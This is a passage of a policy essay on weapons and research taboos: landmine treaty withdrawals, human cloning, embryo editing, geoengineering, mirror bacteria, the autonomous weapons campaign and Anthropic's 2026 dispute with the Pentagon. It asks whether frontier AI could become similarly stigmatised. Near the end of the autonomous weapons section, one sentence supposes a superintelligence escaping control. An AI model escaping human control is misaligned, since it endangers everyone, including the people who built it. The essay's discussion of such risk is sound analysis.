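Finland also decided to leave the treaty. These were the first withdrawals in its history, and the last, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026.

At first the governments sounded almost apologetic. The four ministers promised to keep protecting civilians and respecting humanitarian law. Estonia's defence minister said his country had no plans to use antipersonnel mines, and Latvia said any purchase would depend on "military logic". These statements resemble the American excuse about Korea, and suggest that the ministers knew their actions needed defending.

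By late 2026 their governments had become much less hesitant. *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (The National, 2026) describes the Polish and Finnish plans. *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu* (Portal Obronny) quotes a campaigner on the Latvian and Lithuanian plans. The Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform reports the change in Estonian law.

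| Country | Steps towards having mines again |
|---|---|
| Poland | Plans to buy almost 15 million from Polish manufacturers, with production possible from the end of 2026. Officials have mentioned laying them along the border and exporting them to allies. |
| Finland | Plans to start producing one million in 2028. |
| Lithuania | Has begun talks with Poland and Ukraine about production. |
| Latvia | Reportedly wants to use European Union funds to buy mines. |
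| Estonia | Parliament has lifted the ban on transporting mines through the country. |

Poland's interest in exporting mines is the clearest sign that the stigma has weakened there, since a government that saw them as a shameful necessity would probably keep them for its own border. But none of the five countries is known to have laid any yet, and a country can own mines and still be reluctant to use them.

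Opponents dispute that the mines are necessary. Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International told a press conference in Warsaw that Poland had based its case on Ukraine's experience, but nobody had produced data showing that antipersonnel mines stopped Russian troops. He said military experts credited a whole series of defensive barriers with stopping them. Ploszka is a campaigner, and such data would be hard to produce because mines are used alongside trenches and other obstacles. His objection still matters because the treaty's success had depended partly on convincing governments that mines had little military value.

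Ukraine couldn't leave in the same way, because the treaty doesn't let a country at war complete its withdrawal until the war ends. It announced that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war, which Canada, the United Nations and legal experts say the treaty doesn't permit. *Landmine Monitor 2026* reports that Ukraine is making and using antipersonnel mines, including some that are 3D-printed or dropped from drones. Its foreign ministry argues that Russia's mass use of mines has given the aggressor an "asymmetric advantage". Ukrainians also have more experience of mines than most people, since almost a quarter of their country may contain mines or unexploded ordnance.

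The treaty hasn't collapsed. It has 162 members, down from 166 in December 2025, after five countries left and Lebanon joined during a conflict of its own. Tamar Gabelnick, the ICBL's director, says Lebanon recognised that protecting civilians means upholding international law. Lebanon also had less to give up than Poland did, because others laid many of the mines on Lebanese soil.

### Hiding gas and announcing mines

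Russia denies using gas, and no country has ever left the Chemical Weapons Convention, although it allows withdrawal, perhaps because leaving would look like a confession. The five European countries left the landmine treaty through its own legal procedure, and Poland openly plans to buy mines. TRT World reported the ICBL's warning that withdrawals would send "the wrong signal at the worst possible time", but no ally seems to have punished the five for leaving.

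Ukraine offers the best comparison, because it faces the same enemy and the same danger in both cases. It has openly set aside its promise not to use landmines. When it says Russia has gassed its soldiers, however, it collects samples, asks the OPCW for help and appeals to other governments. Whether or not Russia is right that Ukraine has used gas too, Ukraine doesn't claim a right to do so.

The stigma on gas is probably part of the reason. Ukraine depends on foreign governments for weapons and money, and claiming a right to use gas would disgrace it in their eyes. Those governments have tolerated its mines, and the United States has supplied some. But mines are also more useful to Ukraine, since a defender with too few soldiers can use them to slow an attack along a long front. The stigma on gas is also older, and the ban on it covers Russia as well as Ukraine. With only two weapons to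 compare, we can't tell how much each of these differences matters.

The stigma on gas has survived even though governments at war have broken the rule against it when gas helped them. They still hide its use and treat the accusation as serious. The stigma on landmines had less effect once countries felt threatened. Several respectable democracies decided within about a year that they needed landmines more than a reputation for not having them.

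## Has disapproval ever stopped research itself?

Norms against weapons have mostly begun as norms against using them. The norm against gas took almost a century to extend to possession. Campaigners against superintelligence can't wait that long, because the disaster they fear could follow soon after somebody builds the first one. They need a norm against development, which may have to cover research too. Scientists have come to treat a few projects in biology and climate science as disreputable, usually before any law required it.

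### Cloning people

In February 1997 researchers in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Within days President Clinton barred federal money for cloning humans and asked private laboratories to hold off too. Religious leaders and most governments condemned the idea, as did Ian Wilmut, who had led the Dolly team. Laws came later and unevenly. In 2001 Britain made reproductive cloning a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. The United Nations tried to write a treaty, but governments couldn't agree on whether it should also forbid cloning embryos for medical research, and in 2005 they settled for a non-binding declaration. The same dispute stopped the US Congress from passing a ban.

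In much of the United States, a scientist with private money could therefore have tried to clone a person without committing a crime. As far as anyone knows, nobody has succeeded. Those who claimed they would were mostly outsiders, such as Clonaid, a company linked to a sect that believes aliens created human life. In 2002 Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned baby but never produced any evidence. Such claims probably strengthened the norm by giving respectable scientists another reason to avoid human cloning.

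But human cloning was also difficult, and few people wanted it. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and infertile couples had other ways to have children. Animal cloning continued. Companies now clone pets and horses, and Chinese scientists cloned macaques in 2018. Some researchers had wanted cloned human embryos as a source of stem cells, but in about 2007 others learned to make a substitute by reprogramming ordinary human cells.

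### He Jiankui's edited babies

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, expected to be admired when he announced in November 2018 the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. The girls could pass the edits on to their own children. The website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, called his work a historic breakthrough and then deleted the article. More than a hundred Chinese scientists signed a letter condemning the experiment, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a court said he had been pursuing fame and profit, sentenced him to three years in prison, and fined him 3 million yuan.

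Chinese rules had forbidden such pregnancies since 2003, but they set no specific criminal penalty, so the court convicted He of practising medicine illegally. China made implanting edited or cloned embryos a crime in 2021. By then he had lost his job and his standing among other scientists, which was probably enough to put off most people who wanted a normal scientific career.

The norm had failed to stop He, even though he had told several American scientists what he was doing. Some objected in private, but none raised the alarm in public. The norm seems to have worked better afterwards. In 2019 a Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness. Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he isn't known to have gone ahead. The only other known birth from an edited embryo, that of a third child, came from He's own experiment.

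The stigma around editing human embryos may now be fading. He Jiankui left prison in 2022, returned to research and promotes himself online as a pioneer. In 2025 an American company called Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. But the same year, professional societies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing, and American law still bars the drug regulator from considering a trial.

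### Cooling the planet

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, usually by spraying particles into the stratosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by Jeffrey Heninger, describes a taboo on even publishing about it before 2006. Only one or two papers appeared each year until Paul Crutzen, a Nobel prize-winning atmospheric chemist, published one himself. His prestige made the subject respectable to write about, and by 2009 more than 50 papers were appearing each year.

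Outdoor geoengineering experiments remained disreputable. In 2012 a British team cancelled a plan to spray water from a balloon. Harvard researchers wanted to release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust. The Saami Council, which represents the indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, and environmental groups objected to a test flight in Sweden that would have released nothing, and Harvard ended the project in 2024. The amounts were harmless, but opponents worried about where the experiments would lead. Katharine Ricke, who researches geoengineering, calls this anxiety "very well-founded" in Naked Capitalism's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024). Campaigners who oppose today's AI models because of what may come after them reason similarly.

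Disapproval of geoengineering research usually meant that it went unfunded. According to AI Impacts, most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, and government agencies that took their advice rarely funded it. This had little effect on people outside universities. Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat* describes how a start-up called Make Sunsets launched balloons filled with sulphur dioxide over Mexico in April 2022. Mexico did not say it would ban such experiments until after the launch. In 2025 another start-up, Stardust, raised $60 million, and a British government agency committed about £57 million to research that includes small outdoor tests. Tennessee and Florida have banned geoengineering, and many scientists still oppose it. *Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that more than 40 experts called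 it extremely unlikely to work and probably dangerous. Disapproval slowed the research for years, but some of the work has moved to companies that don't depend on climate scientists for money.

### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, and living things nearly always use just one. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. In December 2024 a group of prominent scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might escape immune systems, antibiotics and natural predators, and infect people, animals and crops around the world. They said nobody should make one unless strong new evidence showed it would be safe.

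Several of the scientists who oppose making mirror cells had once wanted to make one. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a team that hoped to build them. The same year, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy began funding biosecurity work that included the risks of mirror life, after a staff member suggested looking into them (Ornes, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, switched from working on mirror cells to opposing them (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024).

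Ireland (2026) says in *Danger in the mirror* that earlier projects have been scaled back or abandoned, and that the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria don't believe anyone is now trying to make them. Several American funders have refused to pay for such work. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, but Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, says in the article that he was disappointed that major scientific bodies hadn't imposed one.

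In July 2026, the American health department's preparedness office, ASPR, then issued its *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), which prohibits federal funding for creating mirror organisms. The policy does not outlaw privately funded work, as CITI Program, which trains researchers in ethics and compliance, points out. Nobody is known to have defied the warning, so nobody has lost a post or gone to prison over mirror bacteria.

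It isn't clear that this is a stigma yet. Adamala and her colleagues stopped because their analysis frightened them. A stigma has to restrain people who aren't frightened, such as Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas. He told Scientific American that a mirror bacterium would compete badly and probably wouldn't survive well (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). Researchers also haven't had to resist much temptation, because mirror life can't be made yet. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to create it in ten to 30 years.

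Scientists also disagree about which earlier steps to avoid. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that makes proteins in cells, could make useful drugs easier to produce but would also bring a mirror bacterium closer. Fady would rather nobody built a mirror ribosome. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* proposes increasing scrutiny as research gets closer to an organism that can reproduce, while leaving work on useful mirror molecules alone.

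### Were these technologies worth having?

Besides geoengineering, AI Impacts has studied nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) concludes that scientists are especially influential early on, when the field is small and the public defers to what looks like the field's official view. It also concludes that norms are especially powerful when they back up regulation. Korzekwa suspects that if Pfizer had infected volunteers with covid against the rules, it would have lost its standing in medicine and perhaps gone out of business.

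In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), legal scholar Matthijs Maas gives examples of restraint that include radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet internet and dozens of nuclear weapons programmes. But he doesn't attribute most of these cases to disapproval. Some projects cost too much or duplicated others, and some were stopped by bureaucratic infighting. He finds real concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only a few.

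Both studies focus on technologies that people held back from, so they don't show how often disapproval fails. It failed to stop in vitro fertilisation (IVF). In the early 1970s prominent scientists condemned Robert Edwards's work on it, and Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund him. He and his colleagues carried on with private money, the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and Edwards won a Nobel Prize in 2010. Like cloning, IVF had few practitioners and determined critics, but millions of couples wanted the help it offered in having children.

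Researchers may have abandoned these technologies because they were unpromising. This is a serious objection for mirror bacteria, since the scientists who warned about them couldn't think of any beneficial use. It looks weaker for geoengineering, which AI Impacts estimates could be worth $1–10 trillion a year to the world by mid-century at a direct cost of $1–10 billion. But by the same estimate, a single large country would gain only about $10 billion a year, even assuming geoengineering works. Korzekwa says uncertainty about who could capture the benefits is the biggest reason to doubt that these cases show strong resistance to temptation.

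Disapproval can also make a technology unpromising. Nuclear plants became cheaper as countries built more of them, until about 1970. Then regulation and public opposition raised costs, and companies built fewer plants, so they learned less about building them cheaply. Opponents of geoengineering say nobody has shown it to be safe, but they also oppose the experiments that might show it. Maas warns against looking back at a technology nobody built and assuming it could never have worked.

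I put more weight on the He Jiankui case than on cloning or mirror bacteria, because embryo editing was already possible and ambitious scientists wanted to do it.

Even there, most of the medical demand could be met another way, since couples at risk of passing on a disease can usually have their embryos screened.

### What frontier AI lacks

The cases where research stopped or slowed have several conditions in common, though only human cloning has all of them in full.

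| Case | Small profession | Weak commercial demand | Clear line | Acceptable substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Yes | Yes | Yes, starting a pregnancy | Yes, other fertility treatment |
| Heritable editing | Partly, since many laboratories have the tools | Yes, until recently | Yes, starting a pregnancy | Usually, embryo screening |
| Solar geoengineering | Yes | Yes, until recently | Partly, outdoor tests | Partly, cutting emissions |
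| Mirror bacteria | Yes | Yes | Yes for the organism, no for the steps towards it | Yes, mirror molecules made chemically |
| Frontier AI | Partly | No | No | Partly |

Commercial demand is the biggest difference, and in this respect frontier AI is more like IVF than cloning. Maas notes that restraint was easier when a technology needed years of uncertain work and had no profitable uses along the way. AI companies can sell each model while they build the next. Nobody has found a use for a mirror bacterium, whereas AI companies expect the most capable systems to be the most valuable.

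Korzekwa points out that the geoengineering taboo took hold in a young field, while AI already has a large body of research and many people who have staked their careers on it. The profession is still small in one sense, because only a few companies build frontier models. Companies also pay for most frontier work, so a grant committee can't stop it by refusing funding. Colleagues could still refuse to work with someone, and some campaigners want them to, but a researcher they shunned might keep a salary and a laboratory.

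Korzekwa observes that a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine, whereas a pregnancy or a nuclear power plant under construction is easy to recognise. A norm against superintelligence alone would have a clearer moral target, but developers could disagree about which model was the last safe step, as biologists already do about the mirror ribosome.

Existing models and specialised systems could partly substitute for frontier AI by doing much of what people want from AI, just as mirror molecules can provide drugs without a mirror bacterium. Such systems might satisfy a hospital or a tax office, but probably not a company or government that wants to be ahead of its rivals.

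A norm against frontier AI development would also have to work better than the one He Jiankui broke. His experiment produced three children with edited genes, and other scientists could respond by punishing him and tightening the rules. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, as Korzekwa thinks possible, punishing its builder afterwards would be too late.

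## What has the campaign against autonomous weapons shown?

The campaign against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, has run since 2012 and is probably the longest attempt to stigmatise any use of AI. Armies want these weapons, but they had little use for cloned people or mirror bacteria, so the scientists who opposed those didn't have to argue with the military.

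### Killer robots and blinding lasers

In its November 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and the following April it helped launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, has more than 250 member groups in 70 countries, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). Some of its founders had worked on the campaign to ban landmines and borrowed that campaign's methods.

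The name "killer robots" attracts more attention than "lethal autonomous weapons systems" would, but it makes people picture a robot soldier. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a weapon counts as autonomous because of what it does. A drone isn't autonomous if a pilot flies it and decides when to fire, and a weapon can be autonomous without using AI. An army can therefore buy drones that find their own targets and still deny, perhaps sincerely, that it has killer robots.

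Campaigners argue that a machine can't judge who is a civilian or whether an attack is worth the harm it will do. When it gets this wrong, perhaps nobody is accountable, because the commander didn't choose the target and the programmer wasn't there. They also argue that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates that person's dignity, even if it picks the right person. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called such machines "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant", as WZDM reports.

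The campaigners' favourite precedent is the ban on blinding lasers. In October 1995 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) prohibited laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. China was already offering one for sale and the United States was developing others, but no army is known to have used one in war. The Pentagon had opposed a ban until a few weeks earlier. The case shows that governments can ban a weapon before it spreads, even in a forum where every member has to agree.

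But armies gave up very little under the laser ban. It covers only weapons made to blind, so armies kept the lasers they use to measure distances, guide bombs and disable sensors, even though these can also damage people's eyes.

In *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), Rosert and Sauer argue that the campaign borrowed its strategy from those against blinding lasers and landmines, and that this strategy doesn't suit autonomous weapons. Autonomy is harder to show people than a landmine, which someone can hold up at a conference. It is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, sometimes by changing the software, and an autonomous drone may look just like a remote-controlled one. The campaign also started without an equivalent of the surgeons and amputees who had made landmines shameful.

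In an earlier article, *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Rosert and Sauer advised campaigners to put human dignity first. The claim that these weapons can't tell soldiers from civilians could become false with better sensors, but the dignity argument would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake.

Stop Killer Robots now wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants something similar. Cordula Droege, who directs its work on international law, said it was "not about banning all autonomous weapon systems", according to The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*. Under such rules, armies could keep automatic defences against incoming missiles. But the rules would lack the nuclear taboo's clear line, because people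 can disagree about how much control is meaningful.

### What scientists and companies gave up

In July 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. The signatories compared themselves with chemists and biologists, most of whom have no interest in making weapons, and said they didn't want others to tarnish their field. In 2018 more than 2,000 people and many organisations, including Google DeepMind, pledged not to help develop or use lethal autonomous weapons, though most of them had no weapons business to give up.

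A better test came the same year in South Korea. KAIST, a leading technical university, had opened an AI weapons laboratory with the arms company Hanwha Systems. More than 50 researchers from about 30 countries said they would stop visiting KAIST, hosting its staff or working with it. Within days its president promised that it wouldn't develop autonomous weapons that lacked meaningful human control, and the researchers called off the boycott. The threat worked because universities depend on the good opinion of other academics. But KAIST said it had never planned to build such weapons, so the threat may only have made it clarify its position.

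Employees' disapproval restrained Google for seven years, but other companies did the work it gave up. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to design AI for weapons. In February 2025 it dropped the promise, citing global competition for AI leadership and saying that democracies should lead.

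### Talks in which anyone can say no

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014, but any of its 128 members can block a proposal because decisions require consensus. Human Rights Watch says India, Israel, Russia and the United States have repeatedly blocked talks on a binding treaty. In November 2023, members agreed only to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (Human Rights Watch, 2024).

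Some members also used procedure to obstruct the talks. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the meetings, reports that some states refused to confirm the rules of procedure and that it was hard to find a delegation willing to chair the 2026 review conference.

The expert group finished its text on 4 September 2026. It affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts systems that can't comply. Human Rights Watch (2026) says that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text by insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version has no references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability or traceability. The first two omissions matter most for a stigma. Without a reference to design and development, a future treaty might restrict only how armies use these weapons and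 leave companies free to build them. Leaving out ethics reduces the problem to compliance with existing law, which makes it harder to call the weapons shameful.

By then 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, 70 of them CCW members. During the November conference, Krone's *Großmächte torpedieren Regeln für Killerroboter* put the number of members in favour at 98. Some of the increase may be real, but the two counts may also use different definitions of support.

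Russia and the United States can't veto resolutions in the UN General Assembly, where the majority decides. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The first vote was 164 in favour and 5 against, with 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Russia and India voted no, China abstained, and the United States voted yes. The 2024 vote was 161 to 3 with 13 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. Stop Killer Robots counted 156 in favour, 5 against and 8 abstentions in 2025, and 163 in favour in October 2026 (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

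Support in the committee has therefore hardly changed, but states have been voting for stronger texts. The 2023 resolution asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* describes how the 2024 resolution set up informal talks in New York that every state could join. The latest resolution calls for negotiating an instrument, according to the ICRC. Most states accepted each step, which is better evidence of a growing norm than the vote totals are. But most of them have no autonomous weapons programme to give up, so they lose nothing by voting this way.

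The American position has moved the other way. In December 2025 the United States joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in voting against a separate resolution on military AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. That resolution only arranged for governments to exchange views.

### The November 2026 conference

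When the CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, Russia refused to accept the agenda and wanted to restrict the speaking rights of the European Union and other observers, ZDFheute's *Killerroboter* reports. Russia's objections led to some formal sessions being cancelled. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on a binding treaty. The United States wanted five more years of talks.

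On 21 November, after hours of argument over a few words, the delegates agreed on a compromise. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a group of government experts will "elaborate" an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Governments will then have to decide, again by consensus.

News reports disagree about what was decided. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026) says that the countries agreed to open formal negotiations. Khaama Press, which relays Reuters, says they failed to agree to do so. Both reports make clear that the result may not be binding, although a binding result was what supporters of a treaty cared about most. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible.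 Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had agreed to keep talking "for the 14th year", according to WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

Reports also differ on who was responsible. Most name Russia, the United States and Israel. ZDFheute adds that Belarus and Britain had reservations, while Krone lists India and North Korea among the countries that don't want binding rules. Krone counts China as a supporter of a treaty, but in earlier talks China defined the weapons it would ban so narrowly that the ban would cover few real ones. Germany also wanted a binding treaty but indicated during the conference that it would accept less.

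The opponents' arguments give some evidence of a norm. According to Krone, the United States said in a working paper that non-binding rules could adapt faster to new technology and that existing international law was sufficient. Russia argued about procedure. None of the reports describes a government claiming that machines should be free to kill without human control. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, told reporters that Russia is always cast as the villain but "some people hide behind Russia". If he's right, several governments wanted to stop the treaty without other countries noticing. That suggests they would find open opposition embarrassing, although they may just have seen no need to do what Russia was already doing for them.

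### What armies are doing meanwhile

It's unclear whether any army has used a fully autonomous weapon to kill people. *Horror-Szenario oder Realität?*, in the Tiroler Tageszeitung, reports that UN experts in Geneva said there was still no proof of it. According to WAMC, activists say that some forces have already deployed, though not widely, armed drones that can strike targets independently. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) describes growing deployment in Ukraine, Lebanon, Iran and elsewhere, but seems to include drones in general, many of which have pilots. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but it didn't establish that the drones had killed anyone that way.

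Investigators can find tear gas in a soil sample, but they can rarely tell from wreckage whether a person approved the last step of a drone strike. If other governments can't identify a violation, they can't condemn it, which weakens the stigma against autonomous weapons.

Armies also have a practical reason to use more autonomy on the battlefield. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and pilots. One solution is for the pilot to pick a target and let software guide the drone over the last few hundred metres. Most people wouldn't call this a killer robot, because a person still chooses the target. But a drone that can recognise and follow a tank by itself is already close to being able to find one without a pilot.

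Armies are spending heavily on such systems. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within about two years, and it asked for $13.4 billion for autonomy in its 2026 budget. Not all of this money is for weapons that choose their own targets. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons. In Europe many companies want a share of what HeadTopics' *UN-Verhandlungen über autonome Waffen* calls a huge new market. One of them, the German company Helsing, advertises its HX-2 attack drone as AI-enabled while promising that a human stays in charge of critical decisions. Helsing evidently thinks that AI impresses its customers and that a drone killing without human control would disturb them.

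Human control may also mean very little in practice. Thomas Küchenmeister, a spokesman for Stop Killer Robots in Germany, told ZDFheute that control hardly exists if soldiers have only seconds to check what an AI system proposes. Tiroler Tageszeitung reports that AI helped choose the target and people gave the order when an American missile hit a school in Iran in February 2026, killing more than 100 children. The Israeli army has used AI to select targets in Gaza, and according to HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, the expert group's text leaves this out. So a country could obey a rule against killer robots and still let AI largely decide whom to kill in practice.

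### What the public thinks

Most people say they oppose autonomous weapons. The political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans in 2013, and the polling company Ipsos surveyed nearly 19,000 adults in 28 countries for the campaign in 2020 and 2021. In 2018 the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, asked 2,000 American internet users a broader question about AI for warfare, then repeated the question on the assumption that adversaries were already developing such AI.

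| Survey | Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, 2013 | Fully autonomous weapons | 26% | 55% |
| Ipsos, 2020–21 | Lethal autonomous weapons | 21% | 61% |
| Brookings, 2018 | Developing AI for warfare | 30% | 39% |
| Brookings, 2018 | The same, if adversaries are doing so | 45% | 25% |

In the Ipsos survey, about two-thirds of the people who opposed autonomous weapons said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines shouldn't be allowed to kill. That suggests the dignity argument is popular, but people chose their reasons from a list, and many may have picked one that sounded right.

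In the Brookings survey, the same people answered both questions, and some may have guessed the purpose of the second. Horowitz (2016), in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate*, avoided this problem with two survey experiments. Americans were significantly more willing for the United States to develop the weapons if they had read that other countries or armed groups were doing so. Respondents were also much more willing to use the weapons when this would protect American troops.

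*Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2024) reports an experiment, with a large sample of Americans, on which objections matter most. Attitudes depended significantly on whether people thought autonomous weapons would make more mistakes than weapons with a human operator. The evidence that concern for human dignity made people more opposed was limited. This complicates Rosert and Sauer's advice. The dignity argument may be sturdier in principle, but the public seems to care more about errors, which engineers may be able to reduce.

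The public is averse to autonomous weapons, but this aversion is conditional, like its aversion to using nuclear weapons. It is weakest when a rival has autonomous weapons or when soldiers' lives depend on them, which is when a government would most want to use them.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let them control autonomous weapons and lost its biggest government customer. It had signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, and the military was using Claude on classified networks. Anthropic's terms ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose.

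On 26 February Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California blocked the measures while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

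Anthropic gave up business it wanted, which is good evidence of a norm. But Amodei's main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that today's models aren't reliable enough. He said such weapons might one day be critical for national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. He also called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to defending democracy. His statement doesn't rule out a perfectly reliable machine that hunts people, which Stop Killer Robots would still oppose.

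The refusal improved Anthropic's standing with some audiences. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting its position, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours and got the opposite reaction. Its head of robotics resigned, citing concerns about surveillance and lethal autonomy without human authorisation. OpenAI said its agreement contained similar limits, although it had accepted the "any lawful purpose" wording. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later admitted the deal had looked opportunistic.

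Meanwhile, the government was trying to stigmatize Anthropic. It gave the company a label normally associated with foreign enemies and told others to stop dealing with it, which comes close to Adler-Nissen's four components of stigma. But even then, the Pentagon's spokesman said it didn't want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon evidently still thought it had to disown such weapons, but it wouldn't accept a supplier setting the limit.

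The dispute shows that a company can refuse the Pentagon and survive, at least when most of its revenue comes from elsewhere. But one refusal does little to restrain a military that can buy from a competitor. The Pentagon would have had more trouble if OpenAI, Google and xAI had also refused, and disapproval among their engineers is one of the few things that could lead them to do so.

### A slow norm or a failed one?

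Supporters of a treaty can argue that the norm is growing and that only the consensus rule obscures this. Most governments have endorsed stronger language almost every year, and opponents make excuses. The ICRC's lawyers expect a treaty to strengthen the stigma. Georgia Hinds told the German news site heise online that disarmament treaties create a stigma that extends beyond their members, influencing exports and sending signals to industry, so she thinks it's wrong to wait until every country agrees. Her colleague Heidi Kandiel cited the bans on chemical weapons and landmines as proof that worldwide condemnation deters violators. The chemical weapons ban is better evidence for this than the landmine treaty, which five European countries left once they felt threatened.

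The pessimistic view is that stigma has failed because these weapons are too useful. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, an expert on internet governance who observed the Geneva talks, expects little change while the AI superpowers believe they can win the race for autonomous weapons, and thinks it might take a scare like the Cuban missile crisis to change that. The United States has become less willing to discuss limits as its autonomous weapons have improved. This fits his view, but a change of president explains it just as well.

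The consensus rule can't explain everything, because the nearly 100 countries that say they want binding rules could negotiate them outside the CCW. Canada took this route with landmines in 1996, and some observers and former military officials now say that states should be ready to do it again, according to Infocom. So far, supporters have preferred a weak process that includes the United States and Russia to a strong one without them. They may be right that a treaty without the main producers would achieve little. But governments that found these weapons disgraceful would probably want to renounce them anyway, as many did with landmines.

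On balance, the pessimistic view fits most of the weapons that armies are buying. Drones that track a tank through jamming and systems that shoot down missiles carry almost no stigma, and the campaign has mostly stopped trying to stigmatize them. There is a norm against machines that hunt people with no human responsible, and even the Pentagon professes it. No one knows how strong the norm is, because no army has yet said publicly that it needs such a machine to win a war.

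The campaign can't show whether frontier AI could become stigmatized, because it has never tried to stigmatize it. The scientists who signed the 2015 letter wanted to keep autonomous weapons from damaging AI's reputation. Anthropic was admired for refusing to allow one use of its models, and it continued to build more capable ones. A complete ban on autonomous weapons could therefore leave frontier AI's prestige intact, or even raise it by removing the technology's ugliest use.

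The campaign's difficulties don't prove that a norm against superintelligence would fail, either. An autonomous weapon gives an army an advantage over its enemies and mostly endangers people on the other side. A superintelligence that escaped control would also endanger the country that built it, so a government that believed in the danger would have a selfish reason to hold back.

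## Who is trying to make frontier AI development disreputable, and how far have they got?

While diplomats argued about autonomous weapons, other campaigners began opposing the most capable AI models. Scientists, former ministers, American legislators and even the heads of AI companies now say publicly that some of this work shouldn't continue as it is. They disagree about what is wrong with it. Most condemn either superintelligence or reckless speed, and a few want to shame the people who build the models.

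### Against superintelligence

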